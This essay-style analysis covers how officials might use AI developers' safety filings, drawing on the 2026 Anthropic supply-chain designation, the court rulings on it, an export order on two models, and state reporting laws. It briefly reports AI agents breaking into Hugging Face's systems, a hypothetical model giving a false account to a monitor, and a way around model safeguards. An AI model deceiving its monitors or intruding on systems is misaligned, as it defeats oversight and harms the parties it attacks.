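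There are also too few developers for statistical tests to detect bias reliably. In the earlier illustration, five developers have about two arguable breaches each a year, or ten in total. Suppose officials sue over 20% of the breaches by quiet companies and 40% of those by critics, a far larger bias than the one in the pollution study. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual statistical test, a researcher would need about 80 breaches from each group. If critics accounted for half of the breaches, collecting that many would take 16 years. Combining data from California, New York and Illinois would help less than it seems, because the same lapse would often appear in all three.

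## What has happened to AI developers so far

Because there are so few AI developers to compare, the evidence about this industry consists of individual episodes. It helps to sort them by what information officials used, how they got it, and whether they treated similar companies alike.

The two most serious episodes involve Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a security risk, after it refused a contract term and publicly criticised the government. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign users of two advanced models because of a reported weakness in the models' safeguards. No statutory safety filing is known to have prompted either action.

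### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department added an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

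Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis. They always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the written terms, as Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered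 to help the department move to another supplier.

These emails are the closest thing in the dispute to a confidential safety filing, because in them Anthropic privately told officials what Claude could not safely do. Officials do not seem to have used the admission against the company. Their later case was about whether they could trust Anthropic, and Claude's unreliability in combat played little part in it.

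The two sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democratic governments use AI, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said his department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department or anyone connected to it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

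The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence. Agencies with no military role also complied with Trump's order, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the housing agency run by Bill Pulte, who had referred Trump's opponents for alleged mortgage fraud.

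Hegseth then signed two formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them separately. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under one statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation before a trial judge in California, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders.

### The government's case

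The government's central argument is that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out with a tool they depend on. Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, wrote that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

That would justify buying from someone else, which the department was always free to do. To justify a designation, it also had to argue that Anthropic might interfere with military systems. Michael argued this in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that the company could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during an operation if it felt the military had crossed one of Anthropic's limits.

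According to Michael, the danger had grown during the negotiations. Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, used the talks for its own publicity, and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Its leaders had also questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is right, an officer in combat might have had to wait for an executive to answer the phone, which is a serious objection to the arrangement. The complaint about active operations concerned a remark an Anthropic executive had made to a software supplier. Amodei told the department before the designation that his company had no objection to the operation in question.

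By the summer the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model the military was already running, and argued instead that the company might build hidden limits into a future model that would be hard to detect. This concern is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic does train Claude to refuse some tasks and nobody can fully determine a model's behaviour from its weights. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency thought the refusals were malicious.

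On free speech, the government argued that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the term without public comment. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing government work, and officials acted only after the company rejected the term. They also kept negotiating after he criticised them, which the government's lawyers thought inconsistent with wanting to punish him for speaking.

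### Retaliation, according to the California court

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She did so without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. Under the ordinary test for retaliation, the government had to prove that it would have made the same decision without Anthropic's speech. Showing that the refused term could have led to that decision was not enough.

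Officials themselves supplied much of the evidence of motive. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memorandum, Michael cited the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for distrusting it. Nobody in the record had described Anthropic as a supply chain risk before the disagreement became public.

Lin considered what the government would have done if Anthropic had refused quietly. The same two limits had been in force for two years, and in that time officials had praised Claude and granted the company its clearances. She also found that they had not behaved as if they really feared sabotage. Three days before announcing the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote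 that they were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities.

Another of Lin's arguments is weaker. Lawyers for the government had written that it would fear secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have saved itself by signing on 27 February. But officials may have feared such changes because Anthropic had refused to sign, in which case signing might have reassured them.

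The breadth of the punishment is stronger evidence. Fear of tampering with weapons systems does not explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold supplies to the army could not also sell office software to Anthropic. Lin called this a secondary boycott and found that the statute did not authorise it. The department conceded that it had also made procedural errors. When she asked a government lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional, he would not answer yes or no.

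Anthropic estimated that the measures, which officials had imposed through two social media posts and a short memorandum, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stayed in force. California's reporting law caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million, so a loss of $2 billion would be 2,000 times as large. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, many of them worried about being associated with it.

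### A contract dispute, according to the D.C. Circuit

The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

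Much of the difference came from the wording of the two statutes. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The statute in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that people can manipulate a product without bad intentions, so it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

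The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the designation had harmed the company, but it found no causal connection between the advocacy and the designation. It concluded that the department had acted because of "the company's refusal to assent to a contract term" (quoted in Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic*). According to the National Law Review, the judges noted that the department had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of advocacy and had kept pursuing a deal after Anthropic's articles calling for limits on AI.

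Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that openly and in good faith enforced a restriction officials disliked. Party loyalty does not obviously explain the split, since Republican presidents nominated all three judges, though Trump nominated only the two in the majority.

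| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the judges reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct the statute covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier needs a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract term |
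| Whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes; officials showed no urgency | No; a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The rulings conflict less than they appear to in the table. The D.C. Circuit judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower statute, and the punishment they were reviewing was also narrower. A failed negotiation can explain why the military would stop using a supplier's product and bar contractors from using it in their military work, but it explains a ban across the civilian government much less well.

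The two courts did disagree, however, about the reason for the military designation itself, and each has good evidence. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit, because he asked Anthropic to accept a term, not to stop talking. Michael's memorandum supports the California court, because he wrote that the company's conduct in the press had made it more dangerous. Anthropic's refusal probably started the process, and its criticism probably made the punishment harsher. If so, the outcome depends on how much proof a court demands before accepting that officials would have gone as far without the criticism, and the California court demanded more than the D.C. Circuit did.

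The D.C. Circuit accepted that officials had a reason unrelated to speech, even though they had publicly attacked the company's rhetoric. Officials would have a similar reason if a company like Larkfield, the invented developer whose safety summary recorded a late safeguard, disclosed a violation in its own filing, and they could avoid mentioning its politics.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Such petitions seldom succeed, but *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026,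 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In the meantime, civilian agencies may use Claude, but the military and its contractors may not use it for defence work.

### What officials knew, and how they treated rivals

The department built its case from negotiating emails, published interviews and essays, an executive's remark to a supplier, and one agency's trouble with a commercial product. Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's dealings with the government as a customer. A developer that sells nothing to the government would have had no government contracts to lose, and officials would have had less evidence to use against it.

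The case did involve one leaked document. On 4 March the news site The Information published what it described as a memorandum from Amodei to his staff. In it, he accused the department and rival OpenAI of lying about a deal they had just reached. He also wrote that officials disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump and because it backed AI regulation. The government's lawyers later cited the article to explain why the department distrusted the company. Lin gave it no weight because nothing suggested that officials had known of the memorandum when Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March.

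The leaker was presumably someone inside the company, and there is no sign that an official was involved. But the episode shows how officials can benefit from a leak they did not arrange, since they can quote the newspaper.

Whether officials treated similar companies alike depends on what counts as similar. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, yet it did not designate the developers of rival models. Hegseth answered that the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's objections. He singled out Anthropic if selling the same technology is enough to make companies similar, but there was no company to compare it with if they must also accept the same terms. A company that makes its criticism a condition of sale will always face this difficulty, because both its contract terms and its opinions differ from those of its silent rivals.

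A better test would be a critic who had accepted the military's terms, or a company that had refused them without saying anything in public, but neither is known to exist.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute could make selective treatment easier. The National Law Review points out that a company could count as able to "manipulate" its software if it can send updates, and as able to "deny" access if it can cut off customers who do not pay. Almost every software supplier can do at least one of these. If nearly all of them qualify as risks and officials designate only a few, the rest are safe only as long as officials leave them alone. This is close to suspended punishment, but officials would not need confidential filings, and the suppliers would not have broken any rule.

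It is too early to say whether the episode has made other developers quieter. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A group of 38 people who worked for major AI companies wrote that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Both groups had an interest in Anthropic winning, or at least in limiting the government's power. Both were willing to speak, but the employees signed in a personal capacity and the companies spoke through their associations, which may reflect caution.

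Anthropic itself continued to speak out, which it could afford to do. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion after the exclusion. Lin thought later financial results were a poor measure of the harm, because her preliminary order had blocked most of the measures since March. A smaller company with the same share of its revenue at risk might have signed the contract.

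### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was disabling access to two advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not an American national. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the company described the order as an export controls directive that cited national security.

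Anthropic said the government was concerned that people could bypass the safeguards that stop the models from helping with illicit activities. A third party had reportedly told officials about the problem. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. It later restored access.

This is the closest that events have come to the danger feared from confidential filings. Officials used information about a safety failure to take a product off the market while the company that made it was suing the government. But the information apparently came from outside the company, which might not have had to report it under the reporting laws. In all three American states, a way around a model's safeguards is reportable only if it leads to one of the harms or failures listed in the law.

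The order is hard to judge because the government did not publish it. Media reports attributed it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chipmakers about particular customers in China.

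The order to Anthropic was far broader, covering foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. A developer reading the executive order would not have expected a Commerce Department letter to have much the same effect as licensing.

It is unclear whether officials treated similar companies alike. Just Security could not see why they had picked Anthropic, and noted that some people suspected a connection with the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic's claim that rival models had the same weakness would support this suspicion if true, but the company had an obvious interest in making it. Even if the claim is true, a way around the safeguards of a model that is unusually good at hacking exposes more dangerous abilities than it would in a weaker model.

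Parts of the administration also wanted to work with the company. News reports in April said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, and the White House was discussing further cooperation. Officials who thought the model valuable had reason to worry about foreigners using it. The restoration of access fits that worry better than it fits a plan to cripple Anthropic, though a short suspension can also serve as a warning.

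The government could have settled much of this by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and the results of testing rival models in the same way. It may have had good reason to keep the method secret, but it had less reason not to say whether it had tested anyone else. Just Security observed that Commerce may have no other tool, because the country has no general AI safety rules that apply to every developer. The lack of such rules is an argument for reporting laws as well as against private orders. If officials had a common standard and comparable reports from every company, they would find it harder to single one out without stating a reason, provided that somebody outside the office could check.

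The episode could still make developers less candid. A company that saw a reported weakness lead within days to the loss of a product would think carefully before describing its own weaknesses in a quarterly summary.

### The reporting laws in their first year

The state laws have had little time to produce evidence of their own, since only California's was in force during 2026.

In 2026, OpenAI faced an allegation that it had broken its own safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Under California's law, the state's Attorney General could sue over such a failure. But anyone can make such an allegation without a confidential filing, by comparing a developer's published framework with its published risk summaries.

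The allegation could also help a developer that later suspects political bias. Suppose the Attorney General's office does not sue OpenAI, then sues another developer, an outspoken critic, over a similar lapse. The critic could cite OpenAI's case without seeing a rival's confidential file, which Larkfield needed and could not get. It would still have to show that the two lapses were alike, and the office might have adopted a stricter policy in between.

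In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Most people would call that a serious safety incident, but a break-in that injured nobody could fall outside California's definition of a reportable one.

A developer in that position adds to the state's record of its failures if it files a report that the law did not require, but if it files nothing, an official who reads the definition more broadly can accuse it of missing a deadline. Larkfield faced the same choice over the false account its model gave to a monitoring system. Filing is probably safer when an incident is already in the newspapers, because the report reveals little that officials could not learn anyway.

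The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has been inquiring into several AI laboratories. An inquiry into a whole industry is less suspicious than one into a single critic. The commission could still show favouritism later, when it decides which companies to sue, as officials at the securities regulator apparently did when they chose whom to investigate. The commission can demand documents directly from companies, so it does not depend on the state filings.

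### New officials, old files

A developer can guess how current officials will use a report it files, but the report will outlast their time in office. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats also gained the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

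None of those five states has one of the three reporting laws, so the offices that can sue over the existing filings stayed with the same parties. The new attorneys general could still investigate developers under ordinary consumer protection law, and they could receive filings if their states passed laws like California's. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, which makes new reporting laws more likely.

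Congress is a more immediate concern. Its committees can demand documents from companies and federal agencies, and Democrats and their allies have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, joked on election night that his party would need "new forests" for its subpoenas. A developer that wrote a frank report in early 2026, when Republicans led every committee, may find that the report is next read by people the developer had ignored or opposed. Reports could also reach Congress through federal agencies, because California may share incident reports with the federal government.

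On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released Commerce Department licensing records showing that the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. Nvidia makes the chips on which developers train their models, and the reporting laws do not cover it in that role. But its licence applications, like safety filings, contain information that companies give to a regulator to comply with the law.

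Mast, a member of the President's party, released the records openly during a bipartisan argument about whether the administration had been too lenient with chip sales to China. He seems to have been targeting the policy as much as the companies. Although this was not the kind of strategic leaking Larkfield fears, it shows that a legislator can make company records public for reasons that have little to do with why the regulator collected them. Members of Congress also have broad constitutional protection from lawsuits over their legislative work, so a company would be even less likely to win compensation from them than from a state official.

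Nvidia's dealings with the Commerce Department also raise the opposite suspicion, that a favoured company received gentle treatment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with Trump. The *New York Times* reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The department then handed the case to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and sending a case to prosecutors can be a sign that officials take it seriously. Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies in November 2026, but only after the story had become a scandal.

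Companies are already adjusting to the new majority. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia sought out Democratic lobbyists before Huang was due to testify in December. AI developers can also hire lobbyists, but they can't change the reports they have already filed.
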